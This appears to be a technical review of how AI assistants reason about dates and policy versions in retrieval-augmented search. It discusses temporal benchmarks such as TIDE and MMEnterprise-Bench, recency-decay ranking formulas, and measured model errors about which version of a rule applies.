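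The system's best score on timelines of this kind was 37.9 out of 100. The score rose to 67.6 when Min and colleagues replaced the system's choice of events with human annotations, but only to 55.6 when they did the same for the dates, so choosing the right events was the harder part. Their figures combine the check on whether an event is real with two other steps, and do not show how often the system mistook a plan for something that had happened.

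Du, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Memory-T1*, train a model to find the right past conversations when a user asks a question about time. For the training data, GPT-4 assigned a time interval to each event that a speaker mentions, using rules based on tense. Applied to a message of 12 May, the rules give these intervals:

| Statement | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| "We moved the payroll system" | unknown | 12 May |
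| "We will move the payroll system" | 12 May | unknown |
| "We will move it on 1 June" | 1 June, 00:00 | 1 June, 23:59 |
| "We run payroll every month" (marked as monthly) | unknown | unknown |

The open end in the second row is sensible for a plan, since the move could happen at any later time or never. But when a plan gives an explicit date, its interval is no longer open-ended. "We will move it on 1 June" and a later report, "We moved it on 1 June", get exactly the same interval, and the format has no field for whether the event took place. During training, an event scores +1 if its interval lies entirely within the period the question is about, +0.5 if it partly overlaps and −1 if it doesn't overlap. For a question about the first ten days of June, the plan and the report both score +1. This is reasonable for finding evidence, because the plan is relevant, but it doesn't teach the model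 to tell the plan from the report.

The trained system answers without these intervals. A language model predicts the period that the question is about, and the software discards every conversation held outside that period. The filter uses the dates of the conversations, not the dates of the events described in them. If an employee asks what happened to payroll on 1 June and the model predicts only that day, the software discards the memo of 12 May and would also discard a postponement notice of 28 May. In tests by Du and colleagues, the filter removed distracting conversations without losing the needed ones. Their data are chats about hobbies, travel and jobs, in which people may mostly talk about what they have just done, whereas companies often announce events weeks ahead.

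Even the rules for simple phrases can be inconsistent. The instructions to GPT-4 define "last week" as the seven days ending the day before the message, which is 13 to 19 June for a message sent on Friday 20 June 2025. But the paper's own example for that date resolves "the meeting last week" to Monday to Friday of the previous week, 9 to 13 June, so the two ranges share only 13 June.

A third approach puts the rules in the prompt that the model reads when it answers. *Recall What Is Missing* (Feng and Fan, 2026) reprints such a prompt from Mem0, a memory system for AI agents, and uses it to test Mem0 on a set of long conversations. The prompt instructs the model to choose between similar events with different dates by the tense of the question. For a past-tense question about "the" event, the model should pick the latest one before the reference date. For a question about a plan, it should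 pick the earliest planned date.

These rules make sense for separate events, such as three camping trips, but fail when the dates belong to one event that has moved. For the postponed launch, the earliest planned date is 1 June, which no longer holds. Choosing the earliest date for a moved event is right only if the event was brought forward. The version of Mem0 in the study adds new memories without overwriting old ones, so both launch dates would stay in the store. The model receives the memories in date order and could infer that the later one replaces the earlier, but doing so would go against its instructions.

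The same prompt includes the line "The question assumes something happened. Find WHAT happened, don't say nothing happened." It also forbids caveats and replies such as "not specified". These instructions probably raise the score on a benchmark where nearly every question has an answer. In an office, they would push the assistant to confirm the payroll move based on the memo, when it should decline to do so.

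### How an assistant knows what day it is

Every rule so far depends on today's date, and a language model has no clock. The surrounding software must put the date into the prompt or give the model a tool that returns it. Meta's open model Llama 3, for example, has the date in its system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's question. The software also has to keep the date current. If an employee opens a conversation on 29 May and returns to it on 10 June, the prompt may still begin with 29 May, and the payroll move will still seem to be in the future.

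If there is no date, the model relies on its training. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* that models trained to follow instructions give a current year within about a year of when their instruction-training data ends. Two versions of the open model OLMo 2 answered 2023 however the question was phrased. A model like that will treat a migration in June 2026 as a future event, even if its prompt includes a report that the migration is complete.

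A model that is given the current date may still fail to treat events as past or future correctly. van Adrichem and colleagues put each year from 1900 to 2250 into the system prompt and asked models what year it was. They also gave the models fragments such as "In 2027 there" and recorded whether a past verb ("was") or a present or future one ("is", "will") was the more likely continuation. A small OLMo 2 model that they had trained to use the system prompt named the right year 94.6% of the time, but switched from past to future verbs at the right year only 1.7% of the time. Its switch always fell between 2019 and 2030. Larger models were not consistently better. The Qwen3.5 models with 9 and 27 billion parameters both named the year perfectly, but switched verbs correctly for 1.1% and 53.3% of years, respectively.

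This test is harsh because it counts a miss by one year as a failure, and most of the target years are decades or centuries away from anything current in the training data. An office assistant usually has to handle a gap of only a year or two. The fragments are also much shorter than a real question with retrieved documents. Still, the result suggests that an assistant could state today's date correctly and then write "will" about a past event. It would be safer for ordinary software to compare the event date with today's date and pass the result to the model.

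A developer can easily leave out the current date, as *EmailBench* shows (Singh, Uniyal and colleagues, 2026). This Microsoft test gives AI agents 206 office tasks in a simulated mailbox and calendar, set at 10:00 UTC on Monday 15 October 2001. Of the 15 calendar events, which run from 8 to 23 October, two are on earlier days, four are on the 15th and nine are on later days. The system prompt contains no date, and none of the 46 tools is a clock. An agent could guess the date from the newest emails, but one that assumed it was 2026, when the tests took place, would treat every event as long past and find nothing if it looked up tomorrow's meetings.

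The eight model configurations each passed between one and three of the 12 calendar-reading tasks. These failures cannot be attributed to the missing date, because Singh and colleagues do not separate errors about time from other failures, and the test itself has faults. The software that builds the calendar drops fractions of an hour, which leaves four events with no duration, but some of the marking instructions expect the original times.

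### Measured errors

The closest measurements of the plan-to-occurrence error come from linguistics. "The carpenter was building a gazebo" does not imply that the carpenter built one, although "the boy was running" implies that he ran. *The Imperfective Paradox in Large Language Models* (Ma and Miyao, 2026) tested seven open models on 400 such examples, with instructions to rely only on the text. When the text left the outcome open, the models answered that the work was finished in 53% to 100% of cases, and six of the seven did so at least 94% of the time. When the text described an interruption, such as a storm that destroyed the frame before the roof was on, they still answered that the work was finished in 46% to 75% of cases.

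Explaining the grammatical rule in the prompt helped some models greatly and others not at all. It cut the error rate of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on the open cases from 53% to 9%, but the model also began to treat valid conclusions as uncertain, and its accuracy on sentences like the one about the boy running fell from 97% to 72%. *How LLMs Comprehend Temporal Meaning in Narratives*, a 2025 study using 16 short stories, also found that models were much less accurate than people at judging the outcome of an action in progress.

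Ma and Miyao tested models from 2024 or earlier with seven to nine billion parameters. Current assistants run on far stronger models, which may make this mistake much less often. The test sentences also differ from office documents because they describe work that had at least begun. A memo about a future migration gives even less reason to conclude that anyone finished it, but it is unclear whether models are more careful with memos.

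The best-known evidence on assistants in actual use is *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, which the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published in October 2025. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers to news questions from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers and major accuracy problems in 20%. The 20% figure covers invented details as well as outdated information, so it does not measure time-related errors alone. In one time-related error, ChatGPT named Francis as the current pope after his death in April 2025.

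These were consumer assistants answering from the public web, where thousands of pages report that a pope has died, while a single email may be the only record of a company's payroll migration. But a company's collection is smaller and its search can use internal dates, so it is hard to say whether an enterprise assistant would do better or worse.

No published study appears to measure how often enterprise assistants report a planned event as completed, or a completed one as pending. A basic test would be simple to build. The tester would start with one memo about a move on 1 June and follow it with a report of completion, a postponement, a cancellation or nothing. They would then ask the same question on 20 May, 1 June and 10 June, with and without the date in the prompt.

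## Which date a question is about, and how benchmarks test it

Some questions are about a date other than today. An auditor, for example, may want the expenses limit for October 2023. The assistant has to work out each question's reference date before it can choose between versions of a document, and people express that date in several ways.

### Five kinds of question

Suppose employees ask the assistant these questions on 10 December 2026. The travel policy that took effect on 1 January 2023 allowed 30 days, and the one that replaced it on 1 July 2025 allows 60. The index holds nothing older than the 2023 policy.

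| Kind of question | Example | Reference date | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The present | "How long do I have to submit my travel expenses?" | 10 December 2026 | 60 days |
| A stated date | "What was the limit on 15 October 2023?" | 15 October 2023 | 30 days |
| A relative date | "What was the limit eighteen months ago?" | 10 June 2025 | 30 days |
| The version before a change | "What was the limit before the last change?" | Any day up to 30 June 2025 on which the old limit applied | 30 days |
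| A date with no answer | "What was the limit in 2021?" | 2021 | Not in the records |

An assistant must convert a relative date to a calendar date before it can look anything up. Eighteen months before 10 December 2026 is 10 June 2025, three weeks before the new limit began. An assistant that counts back only seventeen months gets 10 July and wrongly answers 60 days. The starting point can also be an event, as in "the limit when the Lisbon office opened", in which case the assistant must first find out when the office opened.

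To answer a question about the limit "before the last change", an assistant needs to know the order of the versions rather than a date. This is simple with two versions. If Finance had changed the limit four times, all the superseded documents would contain a previous limit, but only the most recent of those would have the right one.

The company may have had no expenses policy in 2021, and so no limit, or it may have had one that nobody kept. The index looks the same either way, so the assistant can only reply that its records begin in January 2023. It should not apply the 30-day limit to 2021, because that policy never covered that year.

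### TimeQA, FreshQA, ChronoQA and TEMPO

Researchers at the University of California, Santa Barbara published TimeQA in 2021. They took facts with start and end dates, such as the teams a footballer had played for, from Wikidata, a public database, and matched them with Wikipedia articles. A model received an article and a question such as which team the player belonged to in 2010. For the harder half of the questions, the date asked about did not appear in the article, so the model had to infer the answer from a range such as 2008 to 2012. The best system answered 46% correctly, compared with 87% for people. Some questions have no answer in the article. TimeQA tests reading rather than search, because the model is given the right article, and none of its questions depend on today's date.

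FreshQA (2023) covers that second gap. Its 600 questions are about the world on the day somebody asks them, and some have a false premise. The answers change, so the researchers have to keep revising them, and scores from different months are hard to compare. FreshQA has no questions about what the answer was on an earlier date, so an assistant that always returned the newest value would do well on it but still give the auditor the wrong answer.

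*A Question Answering Dataset for Temporal-Sensitive Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) also tests the search step. Its dataset, ChronoQA, has 5,176 questions in Chinese about news from 2019 to 2024. Each question has a date, so phrases like "July of last year" refer to a definite time. Of the questions, 2,529 are about an absolute date, 736 are about a relative one, and 1,911 combine several times, for example by asking which of two rules took effect first.

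A date filter made retrieval worse in Chen and colleagues' tests. With five retrieved passages, plain search found 54.6% of the passages needed, and adding a date filter lowered this to 49.0%. On questions that need several documents, the figure fell from 26.9% to 15.5%. They do not explain the drop, but a filter set to one date will probably discard half the evidence for a comparison between two dates. Splitting each question into smaller ones before searching raised the overall figure to 61.9%.

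ChronoQA's questions are mostly about events, so later documents won't change the answers. One example is which team won the NBA Finals on 13 October 2020. (The deciding game was on 11 October, or 12 October in China, so the language model that wrote the question may have used the date of a news report.) The dataset therefore doesn't cover cases where one official text replaces another.

In *TEMPO*, Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) collected 1,730 long questions from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, on subjects from Bitcoin to genealogy. Many ask how something has changed, so a search needs to return documents from more than one period. For questions that compare periods, they measured temporal coverage, the share of the required periods that the first ten results cover. Ten excellent documents about 2024 would cover only half of a comparison between 2017 and 2024.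 The best of the 12 search systems covered 72.4%.

Abdallah and colleagues also deleted phrases such as "since 2017" from the questions. The best system's ranking score fell only from 32.0 to 29.9 out of 100, which suggests that the system mostly matched the subject and made little use of the time period.

Abdallah and colleagues then gave the retrieved documents to Llama 3, which wrote answers that another model scored out of 100. Llama scored 77.3 with no documents, 75.6 with those from the best search system they tried at this stage, and 80.5 with documents that people had selected. They suspect that documents from the wrong period mislead the model. Llama had probably also learned much of this public material in training, which left retrieval little to add, but it would not know a company's travel policy. TEMPO also does not test whether a rule was in force on a given day.

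Other benchmarks focus on one part of the problem. HoH mixes outdated passages with current ones, and TDBench generates questions from databases that record when each fact was true.

### Customs rules in TIDE

*Time Present and Time Past* (Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues, 2026) presents TIDE, an August 2026 benchmark about official texts that replace earlier ones. It uses 644 customs instruments that the government of Bangladesh issued between 1969 and 2025. Three are acts of parliament, and most of the rest are short regulatory orders that change a duty rate, a condition or a product code. Like old company policies, old versions of these documents stay correct for their own period. They are harder to read than company policies because they mix Bangla and English, often within a sentence, and 97% give dates in both the Bangla and the Gregorian calendar.

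A language model grouped the clauses into histories of individual rules and wrote 3,050 questions from them. One history covers the duty-free baggage allowance for airline crew, which was 100 dollars in 2012, rose to 300 in June 2016 and fell to 150 in June 2025. Two customs experts checked every question and answer, rated 94.9% fully correct, and repaired or rewrote the rest.

Sobhani and colleagues tested nine models with three kinds of access to the texts. In the first, a model answered from memory. In the second, it received up to ten clauses retrieved by similarity search. In the third, it received the documents the question came from, so any error lay in reading or reasoning. The third test is useful because a wrong answer from an ordinary assistant could come from either the search or the model.

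### The date gate

Many of the reference answers contain dates as well as facts, and Sobhani and colleagues mark the two separately. They call the rule a date gate. Let *n* be the number of dates in the reference answer and *m* the number that the model gets right. Let *μ* be 1 if the model's answer agrees with the reference in meaning and contradicts none of its dates, and 0 otherwise. The score is then

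- *n* = 0: *μ*
- *n* = 1: 0 if the date is wrong, and 0.5 + 0.5*μ* if it is right
- *n* ≥ 2: 0.5 × *m*/*n*, plus 0.5 if *m* = *n* and *μ* = 1

For the travel policy, the question might be how the limit has changed since 2023. The reference answer is 30 days from 1 January 2023 and 60 days from 1 July 2025, so *n* is 2. Suppose a model gives both limits correctly but dates the second from 1 June 2025. One of its two dates is right, which earns 0.5 × 1/2 = 0.25. It loses the other 0.5 because not every date is right. An answer with both dates right but the limits swapped would earn 0.5.

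The rule is severe when there is only one date. The answer "60 days, since 1 June 2025" would score zero on a question about the current limit because its start date is wrong, though it would still give an employee with a receipt the right limit. The error would matter to an auditor, because it puts a month of claims under the wrong limit.

The main results use an even stricter measure, which gives credit only when the dates and the meaning are both right. An answer that earns 0.25 in partial credit adds nothing to the accuracy figures below. Counting partial credit would have raised the best model's average with the right documents by 4.6 points.

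### What access to the documents changed

GPT-5.2 had the highest average of any model, 68.5%, when it received the right documents. Its strict scores on the eight tasks were as follows.

| Task (number of questions) | Memory only | Retrieved clauses | Right documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose among four instruments, codes or dates (354) | 69.6% | 84.5% | 91.9% |
| Judge whether a statement is accurate (498) | 58.6% | 83.7% | 80.3% |
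| Put changes in order (207) | 25.7% | 31.4% | 66.2% |
| Find a value in one instrument (562) | 41.8% | 87.7% | 86.6% |
| Find the value for a given date (363) | 46.4% | 66.7% | 75.3% |
| Resolve a relative date (463) | 11.1% | 32.4% | 59.7% |
| Explain how or why a rule changed (487) | 28.0% | 48.6% | 61.0% |
| Reject a misleading version (116) | 1.8% | 21.5% | 26.7% |
| Average of the eight tasks | 35.4% | 57.1% | 68.5% |

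The memory column is the least informative, because a low score may mean only that a model never saw the order in question. Sobhani and colleagues say they chose models whose training covers the whole collection, but the makers of six of the nine do not disclose a cut-off date. Two others have reported cut-offs of January 2025, and the documents run to June 2025.

Retrieval closed most of the gap when the answer was in a single instrument. GPT-5.2 scored 87.7% on those questions, about the same as with the full documents, but 66.7% on questions about a given date, which involve several instruments. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped further, from 94.1% to 62.0%. An assistant that does well on ordinary lookups can therefore be much less reliable when someone asks about a rule that has changed over time. The search component ignored dates, so using them might narrow this difference.

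The full documents helped most when the model needed several versions at once. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on relative dates rose from 48.0% to 68.0%, the best result of any model on that task. A search that returns ten clauses often finds the version the question is about but misses the one that replaced it. One question was which product code had replaced another in 2015. The search returned neighbouring orders but not the one that made the change, and Kimi K2.5 replied that it could find no such information. It answered correctly once it had the right document. The gain on putting changes in order is less certain because the paper gives two incompatible descriptions of how that task was marked.

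The models judged whether statements were accurate slightly better with retrieved clauses than with full documents. On average, they accepted 69.3% of the accurate statements with clauses and 64.2% with documents. Longer texts seem to contain more passages that appear to contradict a correct statement.

Across all nine models, 29.2% of answers were wrong both from memory and with the right documents, and in another 5.5% of cases the documents turned a correct answer from memory into a wrong one. Some of these errors are clearly failures to choose the right version, while others are ordinary reading errors. Asked for the main legal basis for making rules as of 29 May 2024, DeepSeek-V4-Flash named the Customs Act of 1969 instead of the 2023 act that had replaced it. Gemini 3.5 Flash correctly answered from memory that a set of rules took effect on 5 June 2016, but when given the document, it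 misread the Bangla date and changed its answer to 2 June.

Sobhani and colleagues found that once a model had the documents, answers with the right fact but the wrong date rose from 2% to 10% of those they checked for dates. Answers with the right date but the wrong fact were still twice as common, at 20%, so the figures don't quite support their claim that the typical error changes from a wrong fact to a wrong date.

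The models also tended to answer as if amounts only go up. Asked what happened to the crew baggage allowance nine years after June 2016, Gemini 3.5 Flash answered that it rose to 400 dollars and Qwen3.6 that it rose to 500, but the government had halved it. Without the documents, all nine models put the three allowances in the order 100, 150, 300. Eight corrected the order when they had the documents. In an office, the risk is greatest when a company shortens a deadline or cuts a benefit and the search doesn't retrieve the notice.

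### When the question contains the wrong version

Models score lowest in TIDE on 116 questions that begin with a false statement about a rule. This imitates an employee who pastes an old policy into the chat. GPT-5.2 scored 26.7% when given the right documents, and no model scored above 27.6%. Sobhani and colleagues conclude that models trust a confident false statement over the official text.

The right documents overrode the false statement in most cases, and the score is low largely for another reason. When the models answered from memory, they repeated the false version 65% of the time. With the right documents, they repeated it 16% of the time and gave the official version 66% of the time.

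The date gate is probably the reason. One question includes the claim that a 2017 order set up tax concessions for makers of LED lamps. According to the reference answer, the 2017 order was about mobile phones, the lamp concessions came in a 2022 order, and their legal basis changed in 2024. A model that replied "No, that order covers mobile phones" would reject the false claim but get no strict credit without the other dates. The 26.7% therefore measures how often a model gave a complete and correctly dated correction. For an employee who has pasted in an old policy, the 16% is more worrying, as is the fact that only about a quarter of the answers pointed out the conflict.

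TIDE's documents are also unusually explicit about changes. An amending order normally states what it replaces and the date the change takes effect, while a chat message that moves a deadline may not state either.

### Revised deadlines in MMEnterprise-Bench

*MMEnterprise-Bench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) tests this problem in simulated office records. The researchers started from 30 public research papers and government reports. For each one, they used a language model to invent a company whose staff were producing that content during roughly a week of work. They used the model to plan who would share a result, who would get a number wrong, who would notice, and when a deadline would move, and then to write the messages, emails, notes, reports and slides. The benchmark has 7,140 records, including 4,231 Slack messages, and 1,613 questions. When someone makes a correction, the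 earlier version stays in the collection.

In one project, the team moved a deadline from 1 September at 20:00 to 2 September at 18:00, and both times remained in the conversation. A model correctly gave the current deadline when asked, but when asked for the deadline immediately before the revision, it gave the new one, although the old one was in the records. The second question is the "before the last change" question from the travel policy. Preferring the latest value would produce both results.

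There are 212 of these temporal questions, which ask for a value at a certain time or trace its revisions. Another 212 concern sources that disagree, such as a tracker and meeting notes with different figures for the same result. A further 87 have no answer in the records, and the rest are ordinary questions without a conflict. For each question, a search component fetched either 10 or 50 records from the whole collection, and the model received them in chronological order.

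| Model | Temporal conflicts, 10 records | Temporal conflicts, 50 records | Unanswerable, 10 records | Unanswerable, 50 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.5% | 56.1% | 65.5% | 72.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.5% | 54.2% | 63.2% | 67.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 30.2% | 54.2% | 87.4% | 74.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28.8% | 50.9% | 74.7% | 80.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 20.3% | 38.7% | 75.9% | 71.3% |
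| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.2% | 33.0% | 73.6% | 63.2% |

GPT-5.6 Sol had the best overall accuracy, 52.6% with 10 records and 68.0% with 50. Its accuracy on temporal conflicts rose from 32.5% to 56.1%. Because the model was the same, much of its weakness with 10 records must have come from the search. Temporal questions need 2.9 records on average, compared with 1.3 for a simple lookup. The first 10 results contained only 41.3% of the records that Lee and colleagues had marked as evidence, and the first 50 contained 57.0%. These percentages somewhat understate how much useful evidence the models received, because a fact often appears in several records and the marked set is only one way to support the answer.

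It is hard to say how GPT-5.6 Sol would have done if given all the evidence, because Lee and colleagues, unlike Sobhani and colleagues, did not test their models with only the right records. GPT-5.6 Sol's overall accuracy reached 75.9% when they tried 100 records, but they give no separate figure for temporal questions. The deadline example shows that a model can fail with both versions available, but not how often this happens.

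Another weakness is that GPT-5.6 Luna, which judged whether each answer was correct, was also one of the ten models tested and came second.

### More records and unanswerable questions

Fetching more records can make an assistant less likely to recognise that a question is unanswerable. Gemini 3.8 Flash recognised 76 of the 87 unanswerable questions (87.4%) with 10 records and 65 (74.7%) with 50. Of the other nine models, five also did worse with 50 records, and four, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did better.

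Lee and colleagues made some of these questions by changing one detail of an answerable question, so the collection still contains the answer to the original. A larger set of results is more likely to include that answer, and a model may wrongly use it. In the travel policy example, this would mean answering a question about the 2021 limit with the 2023 limit.

Another explanation is that some models readily answer that the records don't settle a question. With 10 records the evidence is often missing, and such a model will do well on unanswerable questions and badly on the rest. Gemini 3.8 Flash fits this pattern, since it correctly answered only 34.5% of the questions that required interpretation, compared with 58.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Lee and colleagues don't report how often each model declined an answerable question, which is needed to test this explanation.

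With 87 questions, each one is worth more than a percentage point. GPT-5.6 Sol improved by six questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro by five, and either gain could be chance. Gemini 3.8 Flash's loss of eleven is less likely to be chance. A company that raises the number of retrieved records should retest its own model on unanswerable questions, because it can't predict whether the change will help or hurt.

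### What company benchmarks leave out

*EnterpriseRAG-Bench*, from May 2026, is far larger, with about 500,000 synthetic documents from an imaginary technology company. Only 20 of its 500 questions are about conflicting information. A system with keyword search answered 18 of them correctly, and one with embeddings answered 12. These results are much better than those for temporal conflicts in MMEnterprise-Bench, but the task is easier because the latest value is always the correct answer. The questions therefore don't test whether an assistant could tell an auditor what the rule was in 2023.

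The three baseline systems in *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* also recognised all 20 of its unanswerable questions. Twenty questions are too few to tell whether these were easier to spot than the ones Lee and colleagues wrote, or whether GPT-5.4, which wrote the answers, is good at declining to answer.

The researchers, most of whom work at the AI software company Onyx, list "recency-aware retrieval" among their future work. They mean requests for the latest document that fits a loose description, such as "the most recent note on supplier prices". Office workers often make such requests, but the answers are hard to grade because someone has to confirm that no later note exists among half a million documents.

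### What simulated records can show

Companies rarely publish their internal messages, so both office benchmarks use invented ones. This makes answers to questions about time easier to mark. In a real company, the people who moved a deadline might disagree about when they did it. Lee and colleagues know exactly when each deadline changed because their software scheduled the changes, so they can confidently mark an answer about what the deadline was at 14:00 last Tuesday.

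A simulation can also show that a model makes a certain error under known conditions, but not how common the error is in real workplaces, because the simulation's designers decide how many conflicts the records contain.

In MMEnterprise-Bench, half of the questions that need at least two records have evidence that spans 24 hours or less. In a typical case, someone posts a figure in the morning and corrects it the next day. The expenses limit, by contrast, stood for two and a half years, and by the time it changed, the people who wrote the first policy might have left the company. The benchmark provides little evidence of whether an assistant can handle versions that far apart.

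Lee and colleagues' questions also don't require a model to account for time passing after the last message. They wrote the questions for a reader at the end of the recorded week, and the models' instructions contain no current date, so "the current deadline" means the last deadline on record. In real use, months may have passed since the last message, and the deadline may have moved again.

Dates in a benchmark can be unrealistic. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* reports that language models produce recognisable patterns when they invent data, including timestamps like 123456789. Computers commonly count time in seconds from the start of 1970, so that timestamp falls in November 1973. The benchmark also stores every document in a flat format that loses the nested replies in an email thread, so it can't test a forwarded message sent two years after its contents were written. Its invented conversations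 also stay on topic, whereas people at work interrupt each other, misunderstand and change the subject.

The most important case missing from MMEnterprise-Bench is an outdated page that nobody corrects. The benchmark's software checks that each planned error is noticed and corrected in the planned order, so the records always contain the correction. A simulation could quite easily include an uncorrected page by planning a change that nobody writes down. If a limit changed this way, the answer key would contain a new limit that appears in no document, and the best possible reply would give the old limit and the date someone last confirmed it.

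## Ranking newer documents higher

Similarity search gives the 30-day and 60-day versions of the travel policy nearly the same score, and an obvious remedy is to rank the newer one higher. Search engineers call this recency ranking, and corporate document systems offered it long before AI assistants existed. It assumes that the newest document on a subject is the one that applies, which is true of only some kinds of documents.

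### Decay functions

A decay function turns a document's age into a weight between 0 and 1. In the simplest design, the search component multiplies the document's relevance by this weight. Exponential decay halves the weight at a fixed interval, the half-life. With a half-life of 180 days,

score = relevance × 2^(−age/180 days)

Suppose an employee asks how much parental leave the company gives. The leave policy, which took effect 720 days ago and still applies, has a relevance of 0.90. A month-old memo about a charity run mentions a colleague on parental leave and has a relevance of 0.40.

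policy: 0.90 × 2^(−720/180) = 0.90 × 1/16 ≈ 0.06
memo: 0.40 × 2^(−30/180) ≈ 0.40 × 0.89 ≈ 0.36

The useless memo now scores six times as high as the policy. In general, a document with relevance *r*₁ falls behind a newer one with relevance *r*₂ once their difference in age exceeds the half-life times log₂(*r*₁/*r*₂). Here the threshold is 180 × 1.17, or about 211 days. The half-life would have to be at least 590 days to keep the policy ahead of this memo.

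Time decay is attractive because it ranks the newer of two equally relevant versions of a policy higher, however small the difference in their ages. But it applies the same age penalty to an old policy that has no newer version.

Grofsky (2025), in *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG*, adds the two terms instead of multiplying them:

score = *α* × similarity + (1 − *α*) × 0.5^(age/*h*)

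With the default settings, *α* = 0.7 and a half-life *h* of 14 days, the leave policy scores 0.63 and the memo 0.35. The policy stays ahead because the age term can never add more than 0.3. But by December 2026, both versions of the travel policy are so old that their age terms are practically zero, so the formula can no longer distinguish them.

Another common shape is the Gaussian, or bell curve, with a weight of e^(−age²/(2*σ*²)). It hardly penalises documents in their first days or weeks, depending on the width *σ*, and then falls steeply.

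### Recency ranking before AI assistants

*Time-Based Language Models* (Li and Croft, 2003) gave exponential decay a statistical basis. Its "language models" are word statistics for single documents, which give the probability *p*(*q*|*d*) that a document *d* would produce the words of a query *q*. The search ranks documents by *p*(*q*|*d*) × *p*(*d*), where *p*(*d*), the prior, is the probability that a document is relevant before considering the query. Most systems use the same prior for all documents. Li and Croft replaced it with *λ*e^(−*λ* × age), which is higher for newer documents.

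They applied this recency prior only to queries that seemed to need it. They hand-picked 36 of 100 standard test queries whose relevant documents were mostly recent. On the 16 they held back for testing, the prior raised average precision, a measure of how near the top the relevant documents come, from 0.158 to 0.164. Sorting the first 500 results purely by date lowered it to 0.118.

The gain is small and the test had few queries. The decay rates that worked best were 0.01 and 0.02 per month, depending on the word model, which correspond to half-lives of about six and three years. A gentle decay worked best even for queries chosen because they favour recent documents.

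Web search engines also first checked whether a query needed recent results. *Towards Recency Ranking in Web Search* (2010) describes a classifier that detects such queries and passes them to a separately trained ranking model. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2010), in *Time is of the Essence*, used a classifier of this kind at Yahoo. The editors who graded their results took one grade off a somewhat outdated page and two off a totally outdated one. They didn't lower the grades of pages such as Wikipedia entries, whose value doesn't depend on their date.

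This work only partly applies to office assistants, for two reasons. First, web search engines rank pages partly by links and clicks, which a new page has not had time to collect, so boosting new pages corrects a real disadvantage. A plain similarity search doesn't use links or clicks, so it doesn't put a new policy at that disadvantage. Second, the classifiers were built to detect news queries. When Dong and colleagues tested theirs, they counted a query as breaking news only if a relevant document had appeared in the past 24 hours. "How long do I have to submit my travel expenses?" would almost never meet that criterion, although its answer changes over time.

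Dai, Shokouhi and Davison warned in *Learning to Rank for Freshness and Relevance* (2011) that improving the freshness of results can harm their relevance, or the reverse. They found the two closely related for some topics, such as news, and more independent for queries that are not sensitive to time.

### Choosing a half-life

Exponential decay can be read as the probability that a document is still current. In the random-change model used for index syncing, a document that people replace at an average rate of *r* per day is still current at age *t* with probability e^(−*rt*), which has a half-life of (ln 2)/*r*. Choosing a half-life of 180 days therefore assumes that the average document stays current for about 260 days.

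The 30-day travel limit lasted 912 days. If company policies lasted that long on average, the right half-life would be 632 days, and the leave policy would outrank the charity memo, 0.41 to 0.39. One policy is too few for a good estimate, but a company that keeps old versions of its policies could calculate the actual average.

Ranking newer documents higher would have different results for different kinds of document. *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) criticises systems that apply one half-life to everything, and proposes learning the decay from how long earlier values lasted. It uses survival analysis, which models the time until an event, in this case the replacement of a value. *EvolveMem* (2026), a memory system for AI agents, has a half-life setting that can vary by question category and be switched off.

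In *Chronofy*, Syed, Silaghi and colleagues (2026) used data on 100 patients to look for the best decay rate for each of four kinds of hospital record. The best rate was zero for diagnoses, 0.001 for prescriptions and vital signs, and 0.05 for laboratory results. The difference between diagnoses and laboratory results makes sense, since a chronic illness persists while a potassium level can change within a day. But the rate for vital signs is oddly low, since a pulse reading goes out of date within hours and the paper's own illustration uses a rate of about 5. The fitted rates may therefore show which settings retrieved the test's target records rather than how long each kind of fact stays true.

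### Recent tests of recency priors

Grofsky tested the additive formula on 4,500 records from a public database of software vulnerabilities, with five queries such as "latest SQL injection vulnerabilities". Similarity search alone never put the newest relevant record in the first ten results. The default settings did for two queries, and giving age more weight (*α* = 0.3) did for three. The share of the first ten results that were relevant fell from 84% with similarity search alone to 76% with the default settings and 68% with more weight on age.

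Grofsky tested only five queries and picked the best setting on the same five. The settings also did not carry over between collections. On a large set of computer login records, the default settings never found the newest relevant entry, while a three-day half-life with more weight on age found it for both test queries.

Dates have to affect which passages the search fetches, as well as their final order. Many systems fetch the 50 or so most similar passages and then re-sort them by date. In Grofsky's test, the newest relevant record was among the 50 most similar for only one query in five, so re-sorting could not have helped with the other four.

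These queries are explicitly for the newest item, and a new vulnerability does not replace an old one. The test is therefore weak evidence of how well a method chooses the version of a rule that is in force.

Syed and colleagues measured the effect on answers. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash answer 897 questions about news from five retrieved passages. Favouring recent passages lowered accuracy from 45.0% to 38.1%. Favouring passages close to the date the question was about raised it to 48.8%, but for this test the system received the right date from the benchmark. When it had to extract the date from the question, it managed to do so for only 37.8% of questions, and accuracy was 45.9%. (*When Old Facts Return* (2026) also notes that a sort by ingestion time can sacrifice relevance, though it warns against extending its results to every retriever that uses recency.)

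Measuring age from the reference date would help the auditor who asks about October 2023, because the 2023 policy is closer to that date than the 2025 one. But the closest policy may not be in force yet. For a question about 1 June 2025, the 60-day policy is 30 days away and the 30-day policy is 882 days away, so the search would rank the 60-day policy higher before it took effect. The search would also have to exclude documents whose effective date is later than the reference date.

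### How HoH finds outdated facts

Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *HoH*, tested what happens when a collection contains both outdated and current documents. They built their benchmark by comparing monthly snapshots of Wikipedia from June to November 2024.

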